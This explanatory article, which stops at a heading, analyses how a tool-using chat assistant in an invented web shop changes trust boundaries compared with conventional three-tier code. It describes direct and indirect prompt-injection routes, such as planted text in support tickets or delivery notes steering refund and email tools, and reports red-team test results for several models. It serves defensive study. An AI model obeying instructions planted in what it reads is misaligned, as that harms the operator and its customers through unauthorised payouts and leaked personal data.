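# How placing a language model between users and back-end systems changes an application's trust boundaries and threat model

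## What was a trust boundary before language models?

A trust boundary is a line in a software system where data or requests pass between parts with different privileges or degrees of trust. One such line separates the public internet from a company's internal network, and another separates a visitor's web browser from the company's customer database. For most of the web's history, programmers decided in advance what could cross these lines. They wrote the code that turned a click into a particular database query, and a click could trigger only what they had written. Many newer applications instead use a large language model, which reads the user's request and chooses the queries itself. This moves the boundaries and changes what an attacker can do, but nearly all the vocabulary for describing the change comes from the older systems.

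### One request through a web shop

An invented online shop for household goods has an order-support page where signed-in customers can track a parcel, change a delivery address or ask for a refund. The site has three tiers, a design that IBM's *What is three-tier architecture?* says prevailed in client-server software for decades. The presentation tier is the page in the customer's browser. The application tier is code on the shop's server, which holds the business rules, such as no refunds after 30 days. The data tier is the database of customers and orders. The browser and the database can communicate only through the server code, which is why IBM compares a well-designed application tier to an internal firewall.

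Suppose a customer called O'Brien clicks "track" beside order 1042. The browser sends the server the order number and a session cookie, a long random string that the server issued when O'Brien signed in. The server looks up the cookie and finds that it belongs to customer 77. This check on who is asking is called authentication. The server then uses the web address in the request to select one of the few dozen functions that the shop's programmers wrote. If no function matches, the server returns an error and does nothing else.

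The tracking function next checks that order 1042 belongs to customer 77. This is authorization, the check on whether a user may perform a particular action, and programmers often forget it. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, gives the example of a bank page whose web address contains an account number. If a customer changes the number from 901 to 523 and the server only checks that they have signed in, they see a stranger's transactions. OWASP therefore tells developers to check permission for the specific object on every request, and to do so on the server because users can easily bypass checks that run in their browser.

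The function then puts the order number into a query that a programmer wrote months ago and sends it to the database. The database runs its own, much coarser check. The server usually connects under a single database account belonging to the application, and the database verifies that this account may read the orders table. It does not check whether the request comes from customer 77 or someone else. The shop's server can read every order of every customer, and only a line or two of code in the middle tier keeps O'Brien out of a neighbour's orders.

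### Drawing the system and its boundaries

Threat modelling means using a system's design to work out what could go wrong, who could cause it and what to do about it. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* organises the work around four questions from the security author Adam Shostack. They ask what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether the work was good enough.

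The answer to the opening question is usually a data-flow diagram. Software designers had these diagrams in the 1970s, as O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems* recounts, and security analysts took them up as a standard tool, though no formal standard fixes the shapes. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists four kinds of element, plus the trust boundary:

| Element | What it stands for | In the shop |
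|---|---|---|
| Process | A task that receives input and changes or redirects it | The server code |
| Data store | Permanent or temporary storage | The orders database |
| External entity | Anything outside the shop's direct control | O'Brien's browser; the payment company that pays out refunds |
| Data flow | Movement of data between the other elements | The tracking request, the query, the row that comes back |

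Teaching notes from the University of Minnesota identify external entities as the things the designer has to interact with but does not get to design.

The analyst then draws the trust boundaries on the diagram, often as dashed red lines. The shop has one between browser and server, another between server and database, and a third between the server and the payment company. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, calls that cross a trust boundary often need authentication and authorization, and the receiving side may have to treat the incoming data as untrusted and validate or block it. Laurens Sion and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "trust boundary" in a paper reviewed on the Shostack + Friends Blog, so two competent analysts could draw different lines on the same diagram.

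The diagram also helps an analyst find the attack surface, which is every point where an attacker can put data into the system or take data out. In the shop, these points include the sign-in form, the address field and the order number. They also include the session cookie, even though customers don't type it, because customers control their own browsers and can send any value. Most of these inputs are narrow, though. For example, the server can reject an order number that isn't a number before processing the request.

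After finishing the drawing, the analyst asks what could go wrong at each element, often using STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege). Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, argues that almost all the established methods carry an assumption from the period in which they matured: if every permission check passes, the system is behaving correctly. This is roughly true of the shop's tracking page, which does what its programmers intended if the cookie lookup and the ownership check both work. Beyer thinks the assumption fails in modern organisations, where someone with valid permissions can be tricked or bribed. It had already failed in a much simpler system in the 1970s, as the compiler story below shows.

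### Least privilege and complete mediation

Much of the advice about what to do at a boundary goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out what was then known about protecting stored data. The paper lists eight design principles, and Levchenko (2017) still showed the original page to computer security students in *CSE 127*.

Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. It limits the damage from an accident or attack and reduces the number of programs to audit when a privilege has been misused. The shop's tracking page only needs to read orders, so it can connect to the database under an account that cannot write. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends splitting access this way. For example, a login page needs to read the table of usernames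 and passwords, while a sign-up page needs to add to it, and the database can enforce that difference only if the two pages connect as different database users.

Complete mediation is the principle that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude, on the page that Levchenko reproduces, that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They add that designers should be sceptical of any speed-up that reuses the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. When O'Brien opens order 1042 and then asks for a refund on it, the server should check ownership again.

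A related principle, fail-safe defaults, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition may well go unnoticed. The conventional shop partly follows this principle automatically, because it has only the operations that programmers wrote.

Least privilege became a staple of security practice, but complete mediation did not catch on, according to Smith (2012) in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*. OWASP still recommends the substance of complete mediation, which is to check every request, but developers don't reliably do it. "Missing authorization" ranks fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from ninth the year before.

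### SQL injection, and why it has a fix

SQL is the language in which most applications address their databases. SQL injection is what happens when text from a user ends up as part of the command. Suppose the shop lets customers search their own orders by the recipient's surname, and a programmer builds the query by gluing strings together:

```
"SELECT status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 77 AND recipient = '" + surname + "'"
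```

This works for the surname Smith. For O'Brien, the database receives a command that ends in `recipient = 'O'Brien'`. SQL uses single quotation marks to show where text starts and stops, so the database reads `O` as the whole surname and `Brien'` as more SQL, and the search fails with an error. O'Brien intended no attack, but the database treated part of the name as a command. Someone who chose the characters after the apostrophe carefully could add SQL that the database accepts, including a condition that cancels the restriction to customer 77.

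A parameterised query removes the problem. The programmer writes the command with placeholders:

```
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? AND recipient = ?
```

The database parses this text and so determines that the command will read one column of one table under two conditions. The values 77 and O'Brien arrive separately, and the database compares them with what it has stored and never parses them as SQL. If someone types a fragment of SQL into the search box, the database looks for a recipient with that name and finds none. According to the manual for the PostgreSQL database, separating values from the command string in this way also spares programmers the "tedious and error-prone" work of escaping special characters by hand.

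Parameterised queries cannot take table names, column names or sort order as parameters, and OWASP advises that table and column names come from the application's own code. Parameterised queries also do not check permissions. If the tracking function does not check who owns an order, a query that is safe from injection will still fetch another customer's order.

Within those limits, the technique works. The database MySQL introduced it in 2004, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI pointed out with some exasperation in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). They published the document after a campaign against a file-transfer product hit thousands of organisations through this same defect.

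In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that SQL injection is now rare in websites, after peaking around 2010. (Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions.) But MITRE ranked SQL injection second among all software weaknesses that same month. It may have become rare in big websites while remaining common in less well-maintained software, though neither source shows this. Programmers who still ship the defect are failing to use an existing remedy.

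### The confused deputy

The other classic failure involves no malformed input. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there.

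The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

The permission check passed, but it tested the compiler's authority rather than that of the customer who made the request. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties, carried some authority from each, and had no way to keep the two authorities apart. The term now covers any privileged program that someone without the privileges induces to use them on their behalf.

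The obvious fixes work poorly. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into SYSX, but some users had legitimate reasons to put output there. It could reject the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", stating for each file whether it was using its own licence or the customer's authority. That stopped the attack, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two sources of authority.

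Hardy preferred capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named on it. Under this scheme, the customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it. Lecture slides from UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* describe a similar modern mechanism, the file descriptor, which is a handle to a particular open file.

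Both repairs depend on an ordinary program performing different operations at different places in its code. The compiler wrote statistics at one place and debugging output at another, so a programmer could specify whose authority applied at each. The shop's ownership check also specifies whose authority applies. The server has the authority to read all orders, but when customer 77 supplies an order number, the check limits the request to that customer's authority. Without the check, the server becomes a confused deputy for anyone who can edit a web address.

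### Models, tokens, prompts and context windows

A large language model, or model for short, is a program that produces text from the text it receives. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes how likely each possible token is to come next, given the tokens so far. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

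The prompt is the text an application gives the model to start from. Developers often build it by joining their own instructions to material from elsewhere, such as a customer's message. The context window is the single sequence of tokens the model reads, up to a maximum length that varies by model. It can hold the developer's instructions, the user's message, documents the application has fetched and the results of earlier calls.

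## What changes when a model chooses the calls?

A language model can only produce text, so it cannot refund a customer by itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, which announced a way to connect ChatGPT to outside services, explains that the text may contain useful instructions but that another process has to carry them out. In most applications that process is an orchestrator, the ordinary code around the model. It assembles the text the model reads, runs the operations specified in the model's output, and adds the results to the text before the model continues.

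Suppose the invented shop adds a chat assistant to its order-support page and keeps the old forms. O'Brien's order 1042, a kettle, has arrived cracked, and O'Brien can request a refund through either the assistant or a form.

### The refund form

Four of the few dozen functions on the shop's server matter here. A signed-in customer can open an order, search their own past support tickets, ask for a refund, or have a receipt emailed to them. Each action has its own form or button, which calls one function.

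O'Brien clicks "refund" beside order 1042 and picks "damaged" from a list. After the same cookie lookup and ownership check as on the tracking page, the refund function confirms that the order is less than 30 days old. It reads the price, £34, from the database and uses the shop's secret key to send the payment company a request to return that sum. O'Brien sees a page confirming the refund.

The order record also holds a delivery note that O'Brien typed at checkout, "leave behind the blue bin". The refund function never reads the note, and the order page only displays it.

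In the diagram below, double bars mark trust boundaries. It leaves out the lookups that each function makes in the orders database.

```
order page     ──╫──> read order     ──╫──> orders database
ticket search  ──╫──> search tickets ──╫──> ticket archive
refund form    ──╫──> issue refund   ──╫──> payment company
receipt button ──╫──> send email     ──╫──> mail service
```

### The chat assistant

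This time O'Brien types a sentence into the chat box, saying that the kettle in order 1042 came cracked and asking for the money back.

1. The orchestrator looks up the cookie, as the form's code did, and finds customer 77.
2. It fills the context window with the developer's instructions (including the 30-day rule), descriptions of four tools, O'Brien's message, and the shop's help article on refunds. It fetched the article because it matched the question, a technique called retrieval.
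3. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request naming a function and its arguments. Here it is `read_order(order_id = 1042)`.
4. The orchestrator runs that function and adds the result to the context window: the item, the price, the date and the delivery note. Then it sends everything to the model again.
5. The model calls the ticket search and gets back a past ticket about another cracked kettle. The form searches only O'Brien's tickets, but the shop gave the assistant the whole archive so that it could draw on how staff had settled similar complaints.
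6. The model produces `issue_refund(order_id = 1042, amount = 34.00)`. The orchestrator pays out and returns a success message, and the model calls the email tool with a message it has composed.
7. The model produces an answer with no tool call in it. The orchestrator shows this to O'Brien and stops.

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes the same loop and stresses that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives each tool's description and results, but not its code.

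```
customer message ──┐ ║             ║ ┌──> read order     ──╫──> orders database
help article     ──┤ ║             ║ ├──> search tickets ──╫──> ticket archive
                   ├─╫──> model ───╫─┤                     ║
past ticket      ──┤ ║      ^      ║ ├──> issue refund   ──╫──> payment company
order record     ──┘ ║      │      ║ └──> send email     ──╫──> mail service
                            └── results of every call ──┘
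```

| | Refund form | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the operation | O'Brien, by clicking | The model, from everything in its context window |
| Who fills in the arguments | O'Brien picks the order; code looks up the amount | The model, down to the amount and the wording of the email |
| Whose credentials the call uses | The shop's | The shop's |
| Where the permission check sits | In the refund function | In the tool, in the orchestrator, or nowhere, depending on the programmers |
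| What flows back | A page for O'Brien | A result for the model, which may lead to another call |

The other changes matter because the credentials stay the same. The shop's key can refund any payment, and only the ownership check limits the form to customer 77's orders. The chat version can keep that check inside the tool. But a developer in a hurry might instead write "only refund the customer's own orders" into the model's instructions, leaving that sentence as the only check. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of how agents leak private context through tool calls, also places its authorization policy in the prompt, but it does not treat the model as a trusted enforcer. The orchestrator is the part that can validate, modify or block a call.

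Programmers can also limit what the model chooses. In a refund example, OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* advises that if the application already knows which order the customer has open, the refund tool should have no order number parameter, and code should supply the number. The shop could look up the amount in code too, leaving the model to decide only whether to refund. The guide also recommends a strict mode, which makes the model's arguments match the declared format. This prevents the model from entering text where an order number belongs, but not from entering a well-formed number for another customer's order.

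### The new boundaries

The shop's browser is still outside the server and its database still has its own account, so Microsoft's 2026 claim that AI systems "collapse" the clear trust boundaries of conventional software is too strong here. But the four parallel lines in the form diagram are no longer separate, because they now all pass through one context window. The chat diagram also has new lines around the model, and data crosses each of them in both directions.

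A customer's message enters the context window as free text, and so does a help article that a supplier may have helped write. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on tool-using models, advises developers to treat content from web pages, uploaded documents and emails as hostile when it enters the context. The model's answer to the customer can contain anything in the context window, such as another customer's complaint.

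**The model and its tools.** *SoK* compares the model to an untrusted code generator, whose output needs validation before anything executes it. The obvious danger is an unwanted refund, but a call's arguments can also leak private information. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave 20 everyday requests containing personal details to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included private data that the tool did not need. One call to a weather service included a full street address and mentioned a cardiology appointment, when the service needed only the city. Explicit privacy instructions reduced the share to between 36% and 76%, depending on the model. All three models are old by now, so today's rates may well be different.

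Text comes back across this boundary even before the model calls a tool. According to OpenAI's guide, the software inserts each tool's name and description into the model's instructions, so when another company wrote the tool, it also wrote part of those instructions.

**The model and the data stores.** The model chooses the search phrase, which determines which tickets are retrieved from the archive. If the assistant also saves a summary of each chat as a new ticket, a later customer's session may retrieve that summary. A customer could then leave text that the model reads while serving someone else.

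**Tool results and the model.** The shop runs its own orders database, but the delivery note in it contains whatever a customer typed. OpenAI warned in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that untrusted data in a tool's output can instruct the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to use information only from trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before actions with real-world effects. The advice about trusted tools doesn't help much with the delivery note, because a trustworthy tool is returning untrusted text. The model can also pass data from a tool result into any later call. It may need O'Brien's address to answer a delivery question, and could then put it in an email to someone else. *The Claws in Plain Sight* notes that having data in the context gives the model access to it but does not authorize its reuse.

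Li and Xu, by contrast, treat the link between user and model as trusted, because they aim to protect the user from the companies that run the tools. The shop cannot trust that link, because it has to protect itself and its other customers from the user.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, treats boundaries like these as yes-or-no checks for the software to make at each crossing: whether text is safe to place among trusted instructions, whether an argument is safe to execute, and whether an action stays within its limits. The shop's code can check the limits, for instance by comparing a refund with the price paid. It is much harder to write code that decides whether a delivery note is safe for a model to read.

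### Counting the routes

The form version has four coded routes, one from each form to its function. In the chat version, the model receives four kinds of text: the customer's message, the help article, the past ticket and the order record with its delivery note. It can call four tools. Any text in the context window might influence any later call, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible routes of influence. One of them, which no programmer at the shop decided to build, runs from the delivery note to the refund tool.

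The number of routes also grows faster than it used to. A fifth form adds one coded route, whereas a fifth tool adds four possible routes, and a fifth source of text then adds five more, for a total of 25. This count is crude because it ignores tool descriptions and the answer shown to the customer, and gives a route to the order lookup the same weight as a route to the refund.

A route alone is not a flaw, either. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 8,119 cases where real Python programs insert a value into a prompt. They reconstructed the prompts from the source code, ran them, and found that the value left a trace in the model's output in 93% of cases but not in the other 7%.

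A trace is harmless if the program only displays the answer. The researchers therefore took 62 files containing a dangerous operation, such as running text as code or sending it to a database, and paired each inserted value with each such operation. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the value could get text through the model to the operation. For 110 of the 353 pairs (31%), most reviewers said yes.

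Whether attacker text could get through depended heavily on the form of the output. It could in 52 of 61 pairs where the value shaped program code, 4 of 20 where the model reduced the value to a yes or no, and 0 of 11 for general summaries. This supports OpenAI's advice to give the model fewer arguments to fill in. The result is less reassuring for the refund tool, because someone seeking an undeserved refund only needs a yes.

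Standard analysis software cannot make these judgements because it tracks a value through a program by analysing each function's code, and a model call contains no code to analyse. If the software treats the model as letting nothing through, it misses all 110 real cases, and if it treats the model as letting everything through, 243 of its 353 warnings are false.

The model's training can also block an attack route without any change to the design. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prompt-injection flaws that developers had already fixed in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Only six still worked, and they credit the models' safety training with blocking the rest. A shop that relied on that training would have to test again every time it switched models.

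### From wording an answer to running a loop

The shop could have given the model less to do. In the most limited design, the model has no tools. Code fetches order 1042 and the refund article, and the model turns them into a readable reply. Hostile text could still make the reply false or make it reveal other text in the context window, but no money moves unless a person acts on the reply. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

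With a fixed menu, the model also chooses the operation. It reads O'Brien's message and picks one of the four functions, and code handles everything after that. By default, OpenAI's models choose which tools to call and how many times, but a developer can forbid all tools, force a particular one, or restrict the model to a subset. The shop could keep the refund tool off the menu until code had confirmed that the customer had a recent order. The model might still pick the wrong function, or fill in the wrong arguments if it supplies them, but a hostile message can trigger only one function from the short list.

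An agent, such as the chat assistant above, is a model running in a loop in which it chooses tool calls, reads the results and chooses again. Text in one result can influence every later call, and nobody knows the number or order of calls in advance. With four tools, ten calls in a row allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different sequences of tool names, before counting the arguments. Testing them all is impractical, so many companies limit the length instead. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed at most ten steps before a human stepped in.

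The shop's orchestrator cannot intervene in some tool-calling loops. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search, on its own servers, and a single request may lead to several searches before the application receives anything. Any check on the individual searches therefore has to happen at Anthropic.

The breadth of each tool also matters. `issue_refund` does one thing, but a tool that controls a web browser can do most of what a person can do on the web. When one tool allows thousands of operations, the number of routes is a poor measure of what the model can do. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that the 14% that gave access to such open-ended environments accounted for 45% of downloads.

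### How the shift happened

OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Willison (2023) wrote that they made ChatGPT more interesting as a general-purpose tool. OpenAI's own testers had already found ways to use unprotected plug-ins for prompt injection and to send fraudulent emails. On 13 June the company released function calling, which let developers describe functions to a model trained to recognise when to call them. One example in the announcement turned a question about last month's orders into a database query.

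Each connection between a model and a data source still needed its own code. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) offered a shared standard (MCP) that lets any compatible application use tools published by others. A year later, MCP had 10,000 active servers, according to *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025).

Tool use has also shifted from reading towards acting. Stein found that tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. He measured use by downloads, which mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. The foundation, which looks after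 the protocol, has an interest in promoting it and does not give the January number.

McKinsey's survey report *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue say they are scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. ITPro quotes the same survey as finding that 47% of respondents' organisations are scaling chatbots across the whole enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents.

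## Can the model keep instructions and data apart?

The chat assistant's context window holds the shop's instructions next to text from customers, suppliers and old support tickets. The design is safe only if the model follows the instructions and treats everything else as information. The best current models nearly always do this, even with text written to fool them. But this behaviour comes from training, and no mechanism guarantees it. In several recent tests, attackers who could practise and keep trying still got models to follow their instructions.

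### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre traces the flaw to developers' habit of combining their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the model's response as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

Direct prompt injection comes from the user. A customer whose kettle is 45 days old might type a message disguised as a new shop policy, hoping the model will stop applying the 30-day rule. The attack crosses the boundary between the customer and the model, and the shop bears the loss.

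Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the model reads while doing another task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described it when developers were only beginning to connect models to web pages and email. In the shop, a stranger could file a support ticket about a cracked kettle and word part of it as an instruction to the assistant. When O'Brien complains about a cracked kettle months later, the ticket search retrieves the stranger's text. The model then reads it in a session with O'Brien's address in the context window and the refund tool available, even though the stranger never signs in as O'Brien.

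Such an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, either. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model) gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works, it compromises every agent that summarises the email.

The delivery note falls between the two types. A customer who hides an instruction in the note on their own order is attacking through their own session, but the text reaches the model in a query result from the orders database, so a filter on the chat box would miss it.

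### The case against a complete fix

A parameterised query works because a database parses some text as commands and stores or compares other text as values. David C argues that the fixes for other old injection flaws also enforce a distinction the machine already makes between instructions and data.

A model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and the 30-day rule and the stranger's ticket are both part of that one sequence. Chat software inserts markers between the developer's instructions and the user's message, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how to respond to them. The shop therefore has no equivalent of the question mark in a parameterised query, where it could put the ticket and know that the model will not follow instructions in it.

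From this, David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that developers should stop thinking of it as a kind of code injection. It is closer to the confused deputy problem, but the repairs that worked for Tymshare's compiler aren't available. A model's code has no place where a programmer could state whose authority applies, so David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

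The shop should therefore assume that anyone who can get text into the context window might be able to use every tool the model has. It can make an attack less likely to work and use ordinary code outside the model to limit the damage. If the remaining risk is still too high, the job may not suit a language model.

The argument is a better reason to doubt that a model will always keep instructions and data apart than to expect it to confuse them often. A model can learn a distinction that nobody built into it. For example, models rarely confuse French with English, though nothing in next-token prediction separates the two. Rare mistakes matter more with instructions, because an attacker may gain a lot by finding the one support ticket that a model takes for an order, and nobody has a similar reason to look for a French sentence that it takes for English. Learning can make such tickets rare,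 but it doesn't show that none exist.

David C writes that there is a "good chance" that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, but doesn't claim to prove it. That December, OpenAI also conceded that it may never fully solve the problem, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Training, marking and detection

Developers have three main ways to make a model harder to fool.

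A developer can train the model to rank instructions by source. In OpenAI's version, called the instruction hierarchy, instructions from the system or the application's developer outrank the user's message, and text from third parties should not redirect the model beyond what the user asked for.

OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which generates injections for the main model to train on. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the aim as stronger resistance to malicious instructions without losing the ability to complete legitimate tasks. Preserving that ability matters because users often want a model to act on what it reads. If a shop manager asks the assistant to deal with the requests in today's tickets, it has to follow some instructions in the tickets and reject others.

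The orchestrator can mark untrusted text before the model reads it, such as by wrapping each ticket in tags. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking the data made injection harder. However, the model processes the tags as tokens like any others, so they help only to the extent that it has learned to treat the text inside them as data.

**Detection.** Many of Anthropic's products use probes, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second program also checks the model's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones, so an attack has to get past both checks.

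David C is wary of a cruder detector, a list of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. A shop would also have to worry about false alarms, since many of its tickets come from honest customers demanding refunds. Anthropic's injection tables show how far the probes reduce successful attacks, but not how often they flag innocent text.

### Tests with a fixed list of attacks

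In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that stronger attackers could get past published defences against prompt injection by adapting to each one. Testing has changed since then. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason not to rely on lists of known attacks, which can make a model look safer than it is. It now also publishes results against attackers that adapt. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

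Both companies still use one fixed list of attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people wrote indirect injections against leading models. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) covers these competitions. Gray Swan then selected about 1,800 attacks that worked well across different models. The attacks are designed to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money.

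Against Claude Fable 5.1, a single attack from this list succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0%. The 15-attempt figure for GPT-6 Astra was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%.

The Claude and Astra figures are not fully comparable because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left its injection probes off but kept some other filters running.

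Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in scenarios where the model operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% in those scenarios, 0.3% for coding, and 0.0% for tool use, which is closest to what the shop's assistant does.

That is a very good result for the shop, but the list was not written for its assistant, and lists go out of date. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The later Fable 5.1 card reports 4.8% for the same model. By then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and changed some of the test conditions.

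Gray Swan's test is also only partly independent. The UK and US governments' AI testing bodies helped create it, but so did the model developers. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### Tests with an attacker that practises

For its harder tests, Anthropic uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through automated search, trial and error, and human advice. In the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios later used to test the new model. Shade then makes 200 attempts at each scenario against the new model.

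The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards in the last column are the probes and, in the browser test, also the check on tool calls.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
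| Coding | Stronger Shade, with longer and more varied training | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | Shade, tuned directly on the test cases | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | Attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows use the same model and scenarios, but with a stronger attacker the success rate rose from 9% to 57%. For Opus 5, it rose from 3% to 91%. A low rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet trained a good enough attacker. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed in all 200 attempts. Seven months later, the stronger Shade attacker broke all 40 coding scenarios with Opus 5, a newer model in the same line, although the two tests may have used different tasks.

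Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test rather than a forecast, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and every extra attempt increases the chance that someone notices. This argument is reasonable for an agent inside a company, but weaker for the shop, where anyone can open an account, talk to the assistant and learn how it behaves.

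In the stronger coding test, Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity content sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered in place of Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. Fable 5.1 may be much harder to fool than the table suggests, but the filter had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, so Fable 5.1 may have faced milder attacks. Either way, a developer who chooses a model for its resistance to injection cannot assume that it will answer every request.

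The browser test found no successful attacks in 1,100 attempts, but if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of almost 0.3% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 was based on a similar result, no successes across 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's later browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios when the safeguards around the model were off, and in none when they were on.

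In OpenAI's internal tests, which use GPT-Red as the attacker, indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 0.21% of the time and direct attacks 0.01%. The equivalent figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.77% and about 0.05%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Astra had been trained against the GPT-Red approach, so these tests may overstate its resistance. Indirect attacks worked far more often than direct ones against both models. One possible reason is that a user's message always arrives in the same marked position, while a hostile instruction in a tool result can be in the middle of text that the model needs to use.

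Newer models are still vulnerable in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Larger or more expensive models are not always more resistant. The stronger Shade had an attack success rate of 19% against the mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 and 91% against the larger Opus 5, both with reasoning switched on.

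A shop would probably run its support chat on an even cheaper model. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted attackers that adapt about as well as Anthropic's leading models did. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a computer through the screen.

Buyers have very little published evidence of how well some models resist injection. A VentureBeat comparison from June 2026 listed no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models, and found that only Anthropic showed how success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI has since published a result for repeated attempts in the Astra card.

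### How small risks add up

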